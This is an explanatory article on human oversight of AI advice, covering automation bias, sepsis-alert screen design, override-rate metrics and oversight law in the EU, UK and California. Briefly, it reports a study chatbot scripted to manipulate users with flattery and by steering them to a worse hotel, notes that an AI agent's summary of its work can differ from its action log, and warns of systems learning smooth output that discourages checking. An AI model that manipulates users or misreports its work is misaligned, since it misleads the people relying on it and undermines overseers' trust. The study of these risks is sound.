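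In their first experiment, Recchia and colleagues had half of the participants read the model's arguments for both answers before talking to it. These participants moved less towards the model's preferred answer. On average, the odds they gave it roughly tripled, while the odds the other participants gave it rose fivefold. They were also more accurate when the model was wrong, though the researchers had not planned that comparison. Their overall accuracy was 73%, against 69% for the others, a difference that could be due to chance. However, their probability estimates were less accurate, because they had less confidence in a model that was usually right.

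The kind of mistake people make can change even when their overall accuracy does not. Signal detection theory separates the effects of sensitivity and threshold on a yes-or-no decision. Sensitivity is how well a person can tell the cases where the answer is yes from those where it is no. The threshold is how much evidence the person needs before saying yes.

Benk and Miller (2026), in *Same Performance, Hidden Bias*, measured both in 290 people in Britain. Participants saw 16 words at a time, some of them misleading, and judged whether a given theme was present. One group had no AI help, and the others had one of the forms of help below, based on AI output that was right 70% of the time. A negative number means people needed less evidence to say yes than the group without AI did.

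| Form of help | Change in threshold |
|---|---|
| Recommendation | −0.19 |
| Recommendation, with a tool for exploring other interpretations | −0.21 |
| Recommendation, with explanation and signs of uncertainty | −0.34 |
| Evidence to explore, no recommendation | −0.09 (could be chance) |

Accuracy did not differ significantly between the groups, but every group that saw a recommendation had a lower threshold. The threshold also fell further between the practice round and the test in the groups that saw a plain recommendation or one with an explanation.

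Suppose a nurse assesses 100 patients with sepsis and 100 without it. He misses 16 of the first group and needlessly treats 16 of the second. If his threshold for treating falls by 0.34 and his sensitivity stays the same, he misses about nine and needlessly treats about 25. He makes 34 mistakes instead of 32, so his accuracy barely changes, but seven more patients get treatment they need and nine more get antibiotics they don't.

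A hospital might welcome that tradeoff, since missing sepsis usually does more harm. But the hospital should choose the threshold deliberately, and a change in screen layout could shift the threshold without anyone noticing.

Participants who explored the evidence without getting a recommendation spent 48.5 seconds on each decision, compared with 28.9 for those who got a plain recommendation, and they were no more accurate. Benk and Miller also conclude that experts are just as susceptible to the shift, because knowledge of the task did not affect the threshold. But their participants were members of the public, and skill at word puzzles is very different from the expertise nurses gain over years of work.

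### Warnings at the right moment

Another design leaves the advice unchanged but adds a warning when the advice looks suspect. Poonsiriwong and colleagues asked 150 Americans to plan a trip to Paris and research a work presentation with a chatbot. The researchers set up the chatbot to steer them at ten points, for example by flattering them or by praising a hotel that cost more and had lower ratings than its neighbour. A separate program monitored the conversation. When it detected steering, some participants got a barking cartoon dog and a short prompt to reconsider.

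People who saw no warnings followed 71.7% of the steered suggestions, and 50% of them chose the worse hotel. Among people who saw warnings they could dismiss, these figures fell to 53.7% and 13%. People who had to type a reply to each warning before continuing followed 63.0% of the steered suggestions, and people who were briefed before the conversation followed about 60%. Neither rate was significantly different from the rate without warnings.

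The researchers had expected the compulsory reply to work best. With only 30 people in each group, the gap between the two kinds of warning could be due to chance, so the experiment doesn't establish that the reply did harm. But it gives designers a reason to start with the version that takes less effort.

The warnings may have made people more suspicious of all advice without making them better at telling good advice from bad. In signal-detection terms, they may have raised the threshold for accepting advice but left sensitivity unchanged. Participants could flag messages they thought were manipulative, but 80% never flagged a steered message, and the warnings did not significantly change this. About a third of the dismissable warnings appeared where the researchers had scripted no steering. The researchers measured compliance only for steered suggestions, so people may also have started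 refusing good suggestions without the study detecting it.

### Friction on accepting

Friction means a small extra step, such as a confirmation click or a typed reason. If staff must give a reason only when they refuse a recommendation, requiring one when they accept would correct the imbalance. Removing the requirement for refusals would also correct it without taking anyone's time, but the hospital would lose the explanations.

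On a ward with 60 alerts a day, adding a ten-second step each time staff accept an alert takes up to ten minutes of their time a day. A 30-second wait takes up to half an hour, and a nurse can sit through it without reviewing the advice. An extra step is easier to justify when it requires staff to provide a specific fact that could change the decision and applies only to the alerts most likely to be wrong.

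Requiring confirmation only for refusals makes the imbalance worse. In *SimClinician*, Cenacchi, Cao and Richards (2025) ran about 480,000 simulated decisions about mental health diagnoses, with no real clinicians. Requiring confirmation for overrides but not for acceptances raised acceptance by 22.9 percentage points. They present this as a gain in reliability that adds almost no time.

But the researchers' program turned an override into an acceptance whenever the simulated psychologist's inclination to override fell below a set level. The rise in acceptance therefore follows from a rule they wrote, and it can't show how much a confirmation click would sway a real psychologist. The simulated psychologists usually decided in less than 150 milliseconds. Higher acceptance is an improvement only if the extra recommendations people accept are right.

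### The sepsis screen redesigned

The nurse's original screen read "Possible sepsis: start treatment" above a large "Start" button. A better version would show a question before the alert. When the woman's lactate result arrives, the screen displays "What best explains these readings?" with the options "Infection", "Asthma or its treatment", "Something else" and "Not sure". The question has to appear for every patient with a raised lactate, because if it appeared only before an alert, nurses would soon learn that an alert was coming. If the nurse doesn't answer within 30 seconds, or the patient is visibly collapsing, the alert appears anyway.

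The meal experiment supports this step. The nurse also has knowledge of his own, unlike most of the people who answered questions about law and made-up languages. None of these experiments tested whether a busy nurse would still think about the question after answering it forty times in a week.

The alert itself then shows a few facts in place of the instruction to start treatment:

- **Fits sepsis:** lactate 3.1, fast heart rate, fast breathing
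- **Fits another cause:** severe asthma attack
- **Not in the record:** drugs given by the ambulance crew

The last line matters most because it makes the decisive check quick, and explanations seem to help when checking is quick. The evidence for showing both sides is weaker and comes from an unplanned comparison among people with no medical role. The heading would still be "Possible sepsis", and in the word-puzzle experiment the threshold fell even when people could explore alternatives alongside a recommendation. The hospital would have to measure whether its nurses' threshold had changed and whether reading the lists delayed treatment for patients with sepsis.

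The screen replaces the score of 0.80 with a local record, such as "About 4 in 10 alerts like this turn out to be sepsis." The nurse needs that figure to judge how strong his contrary evidence must be. The case for this change rests mostly on arithmetic rather than experimental evidence. Showing a confidence figure brought no benefit in the meal experiment, and showing a count of past cases may not help either.

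For patients with asthma, an extra line reads, "Salbutamol can raise lactate." The nurse can ignore it without clicking anything. A similar line on the charts of patients who take drugs that slow the heart could read, "A normal heart rate does not rule out sepsis." That warning might have helped the elderly man who never set off an alert. The chatbot experiment supports short warnings that need no reply, but its participants were choosing hotels. A warning about salbutamol could also lead a nurse to dismiss a real infection in someone with asthma, so the hospital should count missed cases as well as unnecessary treatment.

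Three buttons of the same size appear at the bottom: "Start treatment", "Do not start" and "Recheck in one hour". The nurse can press any of them without a physician's permission, and each requires a reason, which the nurse selects with one tap. "Do not start" also sends the reason to a physician for a second opinion. The cost model and the complaints about one-sided forms support equal buttons, but no experiment described here tested such buttons with nurses.

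The changes could also interfere with one another. A nurse who has just chosen "Asthma or its treatment" may read the line about salbutamol as proof that he was right and skip the list of signs that fit sepsis.

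## Recording overrides and testing whether they are real

The redesigned sepsis screen records information that the original did not, including what the nurse thought before he saw the alert and why he then accepted or refused it. The hospital needs this information to find out whether the new screen has helped anyone. But it is easy to misread, particularly if managers reduce it to an override rate.

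### What a useful record holds

For the woman with asthma, a full entry might look like this.

| Item | Entry |
|---|---|
| Advice | "Possible sepsis", score 0.80, ambulance drugs not in the record |
| Nurse's first view | Asthma or its treatment |
| Final action | No antibiotics, lactate repeated after one hour |
| Time | 95 seconds from the alert to the decision |
| Note (optional) | Salbutamol before arrival |
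| Outcome | Asthma attack, no infection found within 48 hours |

The entry has to preserve what was on the screen at that moment. By the next morning, somebody may have scanned the ambulance crew's sheet into the chart, and a reviewer who opened the chart then would wonder why the software had suspected sepsis. If the nurse saw the alert before he gave his own view, the second line should stay blank, because the alert may have shaped anything he enters.

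The record of the final action should come from the medication orders, not from the button the nurse pressed. If he presses "Do not start" and a physician orders antibiotics ten minutes later without reading his reason, the log of button presses contains an override but the patient still gets the treatment. Similarly, an AI agent's summary of its work can differ from the raw log of its actions, so *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) suggests checking the summary against the log.

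The nurse already gives a reason with one tap, and any longer explanation should be optional. Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues (2024) point out in *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight* that people who must file a report after each override may accept the output when they have no good explanation ready. A nurse can be right that a patient doesn't look septic before he can explain why.

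The outcome is the hardest item to fill in. If the nurse gives antibiotics and the patient recovers, the patient may have had an infection that the drugs cured, or no infection at all. The hospital can ask physicians to review the unclear cases, but some will stay unclear, and the hospital should record them that way instead of counting them as successes for either the nurse or the AI.

Records of acceptances need as much detail as records of overrides, and an acceptance is not proof that the advice was right. Mitchell and colleagues warn of a feedback loop in which developers train a system on people's approvals. Tired people tend to approve whatever reads smoothly, so the system may learn to produce smooth output that discourages checking.

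Omission errors don't appear in the log because the system made no recommendation. To find patients like the elderly man whose score stayed low, the hospital would have to search its discharge diagnoses for sepsis cases that never set off an alert.

### Two offices with the same override rate

Two invented benefit offices each receive 1,000 recommendations, of which 100 are wrong. Each office overrides 100.

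| | Office A | Office B | Accepting everything |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong recommendations overridden | 80 | 10 | 0 |
| Right recommendations overridden | 20 | 90 | 0 |
| Override rate | 10% | 10% | 0% |
| Total errors | 40 | 180 | 100 |

Office A accepts 20 wrong recommendations and rejects 20 right ones, for a total of 40 errors. Office B accepts 90 wrong ones and rejects 90 right ones, for a total of 180. Office B's staff would make fewer errors if they accepted every recommendation unread, and they could expect the same result as now if they rejected every tenth file without opening it. A ministry that required a 10% override rate as evidence of real oversight would approve both offices.

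Changes in the override rate are just as ambiguous. If it falls from 10% to 5% over a year, the software may have improved or the staff may have stopped checking. The rate also depends on what counts as an override, as RealPage's acceptance figures showed.

*Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025), a TechDispatch from the EU's data protection supervisor, calls human oversight effective when it has a tangible, positive impact on outcomes. The override rate doesn't measure outcomes, so it cannot show whether an office's oversight meets that definition.

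### Measuring appropriate reliance

An operator relies on advice appropriately when he follows it where it is right and overrides it where it is wrong. The obvious measure is how often he does each. But if he accepts a correct recommendation, he may have judged it well or may simply have had the same idea beforehand. Schemmer, Kühl and colleagues (2023), in *Appropriate Reliance on AI Advice*, therefore count only cases in which the person's first answer differed from the advice. They define two measures:

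- **Relative AI reliance:** among cases where the person was wrong at first and the advice was right, the share in which the person switched to the right answer.
- **Relative self-reliance:** among cases where the person was right at first and the advice was wrong, the share in which the person kept the right answer.

Both numbers run from 0 to 100%, and neither means much without the other. Someone who always follows the advice scores 100% on the first and 0% on the second, and someone who always ignores it scores the reverse.

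Schemmer and colleagues tried the measures on 200 people who judged whether hotel reviews were genuine, with advice that was wrong half the time. Without explanations, participants switched to correct advice in 30% of the relevant cases and resisted wrong advice in 72%. When the system highlighted the words behind its advice, they switched to correct advice in 39% and resisted wrong advice in 69%. Only the increase in switching to correct advice was statistically significant, and only barely. An override rate would have shown that people followed the advice somewhat more, but not that the extra agreement was mostly with correct advice.

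To calculate these measures, a hospital needs the operator's first answer, the software's advice, the final answer and the correct answer for each case. It also needs many cases. If the software is right 90% of the time, a nurse alone is right 80% of the time, and they make their mistakes independently, then 1,000 alerts contain about 80 cases for measuring self-reliance and 180 for measuring AI reliance. If one nurse handles 50 alerts, they contain about four and nine such cases, far too few to judge that nurse.

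The measures also leave out cases where the operator and the software made the same mistake. These errors can still kill a patient, so the hospital has to count them separately.

*From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026) reviewed 22 studies and found no agreed way to measure appropriate reliance. Eight studies reported how often people agreed with the AI, which doesn't show whether they were right to agree. Twenty used novices, so researchers know little about what a normal score would be for nurses or caseworkers.

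A single figure that combines accepting right advice with overriding wrong advice can hide a weakness. In the *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026) experiment, explanations raised overall appropriate reliance by two to four percentage points, but they did not measurably help people tell right advice from wrong. People overrode wrong advice in 40.0% of cases without explanations and 37.7% with them, a difference that could be due to chance.

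### Low override rates in Poland and Spain

In 2014 Poland's job centres began using software that sorted unemployed people into three profiles, which determined the help they could apply for. Clerks could change the profile, but according to AlgorithmWatch's *Poland*, early statistics indicated that they did so in just under 1 in 100 cases. The main reasons were that they lacked time to consider decisions in detail and feared repercussions from supervisors if someone later questioned a decision. Clerks had to justify changing a profile but not accepting it.

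The override rate is the maximum share of cases in which staff could have corrected an error. If clerks changed 1% of profiles and the software had put 10% of people in the wrong profile, at least nine in ten of those mistakes would have remained uncorrected. Nobody published the software's error rate, so the override rate alone can't rule out that the software was nearly always right.

Other evidence makes that unlikely. In an official evaluation, 44% of local job centres called the profiling useless in their daily work, and 80% said the system should change. Poland's Supreme Audit Office found the system ineffective and potentially discriminatory. Staff who thought so poorly of a tool would probably have changed more than one result in a hundred if doing so had been easy and safe.

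However, the log may have missed some of the clerks' disagreement. Clerks entered many of the answers themselves and had to fit what a person told them into fixed options, including 22 possible obstacles to finding work. A clerk could choose a different option, get a different profile and then accept it, and some clerks did influence results this way. *Profiling the unemployed* (2018), from the Berlin research institute HIIG, describes some clerks who adjusted the profile to what the unemployed person expected and others who treated the computer as the final decision-maker. The government decided to abolish the system after a court ruling in 2018.

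Spain's police use the VioGén system to estimate the risk that a woman who has reported domestic violence will be attacked again. Eticas' *Auditing the use of AI to assess risk. The case of Viogén*, an outside audit, reports that officers keep the automatic score in 95% of cases. AlgorithmWatch's *In Spain, the VioGén algorithm attempts to forecast gender violence* traces the same figure to a 2014 study, so it may not describe current practice. The audit summary in the AI Incident Database adds that officers raise the score less often when they feel overworked, which is worrying because the software is no more accurate at those times.

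The Star's *an algorithm told police she was safe then her husband killed her* (2024) describes the case of Lobna Hemid, whose husband killed her after she reported his beatings to police in Madrid in 2022. An officer answered 35 yes-or-no questions, the VioGén algorithm rated her risk as low, and the police accepted the rating. The case shows how much an override can matter, but we can't tell from one case how often officers should have raised the score.

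Even complete outcome records would not settle whether a risk score was right. A woman with a very high score gets an alarm button, so if she is not attacked, the score may have been too high or the protection may have worked. Eticas repeatedly offered the ministry a free, confidential internal audit, but the ministry never accepted, so Eticas worked from outside, using reverse engineering and interviews with a sample that it says was not representative.

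### Four conditions for effective oversight

When staff rarely override the AI's recommendations, the deployer needs to know why before choosing a remedy. Sterz and colleagues argue that a person can oversee a system effectively only if four conditions hold, each to a degree that suits the task.

A person overseeing an AI system needs causal power, meaning that they can actually change what the system does or what follows from it. They lack this power if the stop button doesn't work or if their workplace ignores their decisions by default. They also need epistemic access, meaning enough knowledge of the situation to see the risk and know how to avert it. They need enough self-control to choose an action and carry it out, which exhaustion or a very dull task can prevent. Finally, they need fitting intentions, meaning that they want to reduce the risk and have no conflicting interest that outweighs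 it.

One remedy would not have been enough for the Polish clerks. They had little time to learn about each person, fear of their supervisors gave them a reason to leave doubtful results alone, and HIIG reports that the rules made it difficult to change a person's category. More training would not have addressed any of these problems.

A record can provide evidence on some of the conditions. Comparing button presses with medication orders tests causal power, and a log of which notes the nurse opened gives a rough idea of epistemic access. If he catches fewer errors in the eleventh hour of a shift than in the second, he is probably too tired. Intentions hardly appear in the data, but a deployer can look for conflicts of interest, such as a bonus that depends on how many cases staff close.

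Sterz and colleagues also argue that people are morally responsible for reducing a risk only if they have causal power, epistemic access and self-control. A nurse who could not dismiss an alert or see the salbutamol doses would therefore not be responsible for the result, even if his name was on the order. Sterz and colleagues base these conditions on philosophical analysis, not an experiment, and they deliberately leave open how much of each is enough. *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI* (2025) tries to make the conditions more concrete for designers of interfaces and jobs.

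### Planted errors

The most direct way to test whether operators catch wrong advice is to deliberately give them some. Mitchell and colleagues call these planted errors canaries and suggest that an operator who misses one could be given a break, a different task or retraining. Airports test security staff similarly, by inserting images of weapons into X-rays of passengers' bags.

An operator who rejects everything would catch every planted error, so the deployer also has to include recommendations it knows are right in the test and count how many of those the operator rejects.

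The test also needs enough planted errors. A nurse who catches 12 of 20 has a catch rate of 60%, but the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 39% to 78%. A whole ward's results are much more informative than one person's.

Planted errors can also make oversight look better than it is. They may be more obvious than the software's real mistakes, and by making errors more common they may keep staff more alert than usual. Nurses who know about the tests may start to dismiss strange alerts as probable tests, and one of those alerts could be real.

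Testing staff with false recommendations raises the most serious ethical problem in a hospital. A false sepsis alert about a real patient could lead a nurse to give unnecessary antibiotics or draw the nurse away from someone who is dying. Holding back every accepted order to check whether it came from a test would delay real treatment. Using past cases in a training session is safer, although nurses probably concentrate harder there than on a night shift. A welfare office can more easily add an invented claimant to the queue, since it can stop the payment or penalty before it affects anyone. In both settings, staff should know that tests happen, even if they don't know when.

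### Blind second review

In a blind second review, another qualified person judges a finished case without seeing the advice, the first decision or what happened afterwards. If the reviewer could see the advice, it might mislead them in the same way it misled the operator.

This method would quickly tell the two invented offices apart. A reviewer who never made mistakes and checked 50 overrides from each office would expect to find about 40 justified in Office A and five in Office B. In 50 acceptances from each, the reviewer would expect about one mistake in Office A and five in Office B. Random samples matter because supervisors who choose the files may pick the overrides they already dislike.

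Reviewers make mistakes and disagree, so at least some files need two of them. They also work from the written record, which puts them at a disadvantage in the cases where overrides are most valuable. A reviewer who sees a racing heart and raised lactate, but not the ambulance crew's sheet, may conclude that the nurse was wrong to withhold antibiotics. One solution is for the reviewer to judge the case first, then read the nurse's note and decide whether to change that judgement.

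A second review poses little risk to patients, although it gives another person access to their private records. If the reviewer finds a mistake that is still causing harm, such as a benefit wrongly stopped last month, the office has to correct it as well as count it.

### Review times

It costs almost nothing to have software record how long operators take. Mitchell and colleagues suggest looking for review times that fall while approval rates stay the same, or that don't rise when the work gets more complex. They also propose tracking whether people ask for more information when more is at stake.

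Very short review times can reveal rubber-stamping, because a caseworker who approves 40 files in two minutes cannot have read them. Longer times are much less informative, since she may have spent four minutes reading a file or talking on the phone. A quick decision can also be legitimate. A nurse who has just read the ambulance sheet and entered his own view may need only three seconds to judge the alert.

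Operators who know that managers track their review times can leave a file open while they do something else. Mitchell and colleagues cite Goodhart's law, the tendency of a measure to become less useful once people have a reason to aim for it. Timing every click is also intrusive. A hospital could learn most of what it needs from the typical review time on each ward at different hours, and then look into the wards where that time suddenly drops.

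### Comparison with decisions made without advice

None of these tests shows whether the operator does better with the software than without it. To find out, a deployer can hide the advice in a random selection of cases while still recording what the software would have recommended. The deployer can then compare the results of the operator alone, the software alone, and the operator with advice.

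*A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance* (2024) adds another benchmark, the result of combining the operator's predictions with the software's in the best possible way. If this result is barely better than the software's alone, the operator has little to add, and training in when to override won't change that.

In Schemmer and colleagues' experiment, participants resisted wrong advice about 70% of the time, but receiving advice did not improve their accuracy over their first answers by more than the margin of error. Measuring only their resistance to wrong advice would have made the system look more useful than it was.

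A patient could die if a sepsis alert is withheld. A randomised comparison is defensible only while clinicians don't know whether the alerts help, and an ethics committee should approve it first. A hospital that is still introducing the software can start it on different wards at different times, in random order, and compare the wards that have it with those still waiting. This delays the alerts for some patients, but the hospital may not have had the staff to start everywhere at once anyway.

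The comparison becomes harder to interpret after staff have used the software for years. Mitchell and colleagues argue that relying on automation weakens the skills people need to oversee it, so a nurse who loses the alerts may do worse than before the hospital bought them. They recommend that staff regularly do the task unaided to keep those skills. If the hospital recorded these sessions, it could also see whether unaided performance was getting worse.

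### Who may see named records

All of these tests produce information about individual employees. Mitchell and colleagues acknowledge that such monitoring is workplace surveillance and that an employer could reuse the data to evaluate performance. If a nurse accepts an alert he doubts because he fears this, his acceptance will look like agreement in the record.

The patient's chart has to name the person who made the decision, but the hospital can keep a separate copy for analysis, with codes in place of names. A small team outside the nurse's chain of command would hold the key matching codes to names, so it could still ask the nurse about a case.

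The nurse should see his own decisions together with what happened to the patients, which is feedback some clinicians in the TREWS interviews wanted. His manager would see only totals for a ward or a month, and only when enough people had contributed to them, because on a ward with one night nurse, the "night shift average" is that nurse's personal record.

The hospital should put these limits in writing before it collects any data, as far as the law lets it restrict who sees the data. It should also state the exceptions, such as evidence that someone harmed a patient deliberately or falsified the record.

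### What aviation offers as a model

Aviation has long learned from mistakes without punishing the people who report them. Since 1976, pilots, air traffic controllers and others in the United States have been able to send confidential reports to the Aviation Safety Reporting System. The reports go to NASA, which has no power to punish the senders, rather than to the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which does.

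NASA's analysts can phone the person who wrote a report if something is unclear. They then remove the identifying details, return the part of the form with the person's name, and add the report to a database that anyone can search.

The system also gives people a reason to report. If a pilot breaks a rule unintentionally and reports it within ten days, the FAA will generally not fine the pilot or suspend the licence, although it may still record the violation. The protection does not cover crimes, accidents or pilots the FAA found to have broken a rule in the previous five years.

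Hospitals could copy much of this. A nurse who accepted a bad alert, or rejected a good one, could report it to a body that serves several hospitals and has no power over his job. Reports from different hospitals might reveal that the same software repeatedly makes errors with asthma patients, which no single ward would see often enough to notice.

Excluding accidents would leave a serious gap for nurses, who most need protection after an honest mistake has harmed a patient. A hospital also logs every click, so it could discipline a nurse without using his report. It would have to extend the promise to the log as well.

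Voluntary reports can't replace the other tests, because nobody knows how many mistakes go unreported, and people can only report the mistakes they notice. A nurse who never picked up the ambulance crew's sheet wouldn't know he had anything to report.

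## What the law requires

A hospital can withdraw its promise not to punish honest overrides after a single widely reported death. A law is harder to withdraw, but laws on human oversight vary in what they protect. Some require software to include a way to reject its output, and others require an operator with the authority and skill to use it. A few protect that operator from punishment. Data protection laws mostly protect the people affected instead, by giving a patient, tenant or worker the right to have a person review the decision.

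A law can require a way to override an AI recommendation without ensuring that it is easy to use. For example, a hospital's software might have a button for dismissing sepsis alerts that only a physician can press. The hospital would still comply with a law that required only a button.

### What the EU AI Act asks of providers

The AI Act, the EU's main law on AI, sets detailed duties for high-risk systems. High-risk systems include safety components of regulated products and systems for sensitive areas such as education, asylum and criminal proceedings. The European Commission estimated that 5 to 15% of AI systems on the EU market are high-risk (Laux and Ruschemeier, 2025, *Automation Bias in the AI Act*).

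Article 14 requires the provider, the organisation that supplies an AI system, to design it so that people can oversee it effectively. Those people must be able to understand the system's limits, interpret its output and stop it safely. They must also be able to decide not to use it in a particular case, or to "disregard, override or reverse" its output. The power to reverse matters most when a system acts unless somebody objects, because the operator may discover a mistake only after the deadline for objecting.

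A stricter rule covers systems that identify people at a distance, for example by their faces. Nobody may act on a match until at least two competent people have separately verified it, with some exceptions for police and border authorities. Two people who check separately are less likely to talk each other into the same mistake than two who work side by side. In Skitka's flight experiments, the pairs worked side by side, and having a second crew member made no significant difference to errors.

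Article 14 also requires that overseers be able to "remain aware" of automation bias. Laux and Ruschemeier believe this is the first EU rule to name a cognitive bias, and they found nothing in the Act's drafting history to explain why it names only this one. The article doesn't mention the opposite problem, algorithm aversion. A provider could meet the awareness duty with a warning that makes operators more suspicious of all advice, including correct advice.

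These duties don't apply yet. The EU's Digital Omnibus, a package of amendments in force since 27 July 2026, postponed them to 2 December 2027 for high-risk uses such as asylum and education, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products. The National Law Review reported both dates in *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026). Sepsis software that needs outside certification as a medical device would generally fall under the later date.

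### Authority, and who has to prevent automation bias

Article 26 requires deployers to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority, and to give them the necessary support. Deployers must also keep the system's automatic logs for at least six months.

If a hospital makes a nurse responsible for overseeing sepsis alerts but lets only physicians dismiss them, the nurse lacks the authority that Article 26 requires. The hospital could fix this by letting the nurse dismiss alerts. It could instead name a physician as the overseer and change nothing else, so the nurse would still have to find the physician to get an alert dismissed. The second solution appears to comply, but a regulator could ask whether a physician on another floor can oversee the system effectively. "Necessary support" might also cover staffing, but the Act doesn't set a number of patients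 per nurse or a minimum time per alert.

Laux and Ruschemeier object to how the Act divides these duties. The provider has to make awareness of automation bias possible, but the bias occurs in the deployer's workplace, where the provider can add an on-screen warning but has no control over management, targets or workload, such as how many patients a nurse has.

The Act lets a provider specify some oversight measures for the deployer to take, and Article 26 requires deployers to follow the instructions for use. A provider could therefore state that nobody should handle more than ten alerts an hour. But it has little commercial reason to do so, because a hospital that reads this may buy a competitor's product with fewer conditions.

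Awareness is also a modest aim, since the students whom Skitka taught about omission and commission errors still followed many wrong recommendations. Laux and Ruschemeier add that the duty will be hard to enforce. To prove that automation bias affected a decision, a regulator would need to know the right decision, which nobody can establish in many cases. A regulator would have better evidence from many cases with known outcomes, but few deployers keep good enough records.

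They propose that harmonised standards, which translate the Act into technical specifications, should refer to current research on automation bias and hold both deployers and providers accountable. For instance, a standard could require providers, before selling a system, to test whether users catch planted errors. This would improve on a warning label, provided the test reflected normal working conditions.

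### Decisions by software alone

Article 22 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives people a right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if it has legal or similarly significant effects on them. The exceptions are decisions that are necessary for a contract, authorised by law or based on the person's explicit consent. Where a company relies on a contract or consent, the person can still demand human intervention, give their view and contest the decision.

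Under guidance from the EU's data protection authorities, an organization can't avoid the rules on "solely" automated decisions by having an employee click "approve" on everything. The person overseeing the decision must have the authority and competence to change it and must consider all the relevant data.

In December 2023, the EU's Court of Justice held that calculating a credit score is itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it. The case concerned SCHUFA, a German company that calculates credit scores. A bank had refused someone a loan after receiving a poor score from SCHUFA. SCHUFA argued that it only supplied information and that its customers made the decisions, but the German court that referred the case had found that a poor score almost always led to a refusal.

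This closed a gap much like the one Elish describes with her crumple zone. SCHUFA could have pointed to the bank's final say, and the bank could have replied that it didn't know how SCHUFA calculated the score. Under the judgment, the company that produces a score can be responsible for a decision even if an employee elsewhere had the formal power to ignore the score.

The court did not set a percentage at which reliance becomes strong. A clerk who follows 99 scores in 100 seems to rely on them strongly, but if the scores are nearly always right, a careful clerk would follow almost all of them too. If an override rate near zero suggests that the software is making the decisions, an employer might be tempted to have staff override a few recommendations each week for appearances. Regulators would do better to ask what staff looked at and whether they could have reached a different result.

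The right to human intervention may not correct a mistake, because a reviewer who reads the score before the applicant's objections can accept the same wrong advice as the first employee. Article 22 does not require the company to hide the score from the reviewer.

The Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 replaced Article 22 of the UK GDPR. Under the Act, a decision is based solely on automated processing if there is no meaningful human involvement in taking it. Anyone applying this test must consider, among other things, how far the decision relies on profiling, and ministers can make regulations about what counts as meaningful involvement.

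The same reform lets companies make most automated decisions without a human, as long as they tell the people affected, let them respond and offer human intervention on request. Stricter limits remain for decisions based on sensitive data such as health records. For many decisions, the test therefore now determines whether the affected person gets these safeguards, rather than whether the software may decide.

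The Home Office's IPIC tool shows why the word "meaningful" has to exclude some kinds of human involvement. An official has to enter an accepted recommendation in the casework system, so a person is involved. But if a backlog leads her to enter whatever the tool recommends, her involvement is clerical, and it is hard to see how it could count as meaningful.

### California's definition of human involvement

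California's privacy agency has written a more precise test. Its regulations on automated decision-making cover decisions about matters such as housing, jobs, loans and healthcare, and businesses already using the technology have until 1 January 2027 to comply. The rules apply if a business uses software to make such a decision without human involvement. To count as involved, a person must:

- know how to interpret the output and use it to make the decision
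- review and analyse the output and any other relevant information
- have the authority to make or change the decision based on that analysis.

A landlord's employee who screens 60 applicants in an hour and rejects everyone the software marks red does not count as human oversight, even if she has the authority to choose differently, because she hasn't analysed anything besides the software's output. She probably does count if she reads each applicant's references and can accept an applicant marked red.

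If the landlord's reviewer counts as human oversight, the rules don't cover the software at all, and applicants lose the rights the rules would have given them, such as the right to opt out of the automated decision in some cases. This gives the landlord a reason to employ a careful reviewer, but it also means applicants have the least protection when the landlord overstates how careful she is.

The test covers what the reviewer knows, does and has the authority to decide, but not whether she has to write a report each time she disagrees with the software or whether her manager counts those disagreements. A reviewer could meet all three conditions and still find it easier to agree. The rules also don't cover most hospitals, because California's privacy law applies to for-profit businesses and exempts much medical information.

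### Protection for staff at delivery and ride platforms

The EU's Platform Work Directive covers digital labour platforms, such as food-delivery and ride-hailing companies, whose software assigns jobs and rates workers. Article 10 requires these companies to employ enough people to oversee the software effectively. Those people must have the competence, training and authority to do this, including the authority to override automated decisions. The company may not dismiss, discipline or mistreat them for doing this work.

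Suppose a platform's software recommends suspending a courier for ten late deliveries, but an employee sees that a flood had closed the main road and cancels the suspension. Article 10 bars her employer from giving her a poor evaluation for reducing the number of suspensions. It also requires a human to make any decision to suspend or close a worker's account. Article 11 lets the courier demand a review, with an answer within two weeks.

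The protection covers only people whom the company has charged with oversight, so a customer-service agent who overrides the software while handling a complaint might fall outside it. It also doesn't cover nurses in hospitals, caseworkers or property managers. The AI Act requires deployers to give overseers authority, but it contains no similar ban on punishing them for using it. An employee fired for using that authority could argue that it is worthless if using it can get her fired, and a court might agree, but she could make that argument only after losing her job.

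EU countries have until 2 December 2026 to write the directive into national law. A directive generally can't be enforced against a private employer by itself, so an employee in a country that misses the deadline would have to wait for the national law. Countries often miss such deadlines.

### The laws California signed in September 2026

On 30 September 2026, Governor Gavin Newsom signed two bills relevant to overrides. The first, AB 1979, applies to hospitals, clinics and physicians' offices from 1 January 2027. It covers AI systems whose predictions or recommendations inform decisions about diagnosis, treatment or the timing of care, which would include sepsis alerts. According to Sheppard's *California Enacts New Safeguards For Clinical AI And Health Care Chatbot Privacy* (2026), facilities must take reasonable steps to preserve a licensed clinician's ability to exercise independent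 professional judgment when such a system informs care. They may not let AI perform clinical functions that require a licence, or use it to direct unlicensed staff to perform them.

*Keeping Humans In The Loop* (2026), from another law firm, Holland & Knight, presents the main duty a little differently, as ensuring that a clinician exercises independent judgment. This would be much more demanding than preserving the ability to exercise judgment, because a nurse who accepts every alert unread still has that ability but isn't using it. Nonalgorithmic's *California kept clinical judgment in the law* (2026), by the physician Azra Bihorac, also describes the duty as preserving judgment.

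"Reasonable steps" could include limiting the effort an override takes. A nurse might argue that a hospital does not preserve his judgment if he has to find a physician every time he uses it. The law does not settle that question, and it gives licensing boards, rather than the nurse, the main role in enforcement. A medical board can discipline a physician who breaks the law, but that does little to help a nurse whose manager has put him on permanent night shifts.

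The second law, SB 947, takes effect on 1 July 2027 and covers employers in general. It bars them from relying "solely" on AI to discipline or dismiss workers, as Los Angeles Times' *These new California laws test whether we still set the national agenda* (2026) reports. CBS News' *Newsom signs laws protecting California workers from AI risks* describes the law less accurately, as a ban on relying on AI to decide to fire someone. According to Holland & Knight, a human must corroborate the software's output with other evidence, such as personnel files, a supervisor's review or the employee's work.

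Newsom had vetoed a similar bill, SB 7, the year before. He objected that it imposed "overly broad restrictions" and required notices even for harmless tools, according to the National Law Review.

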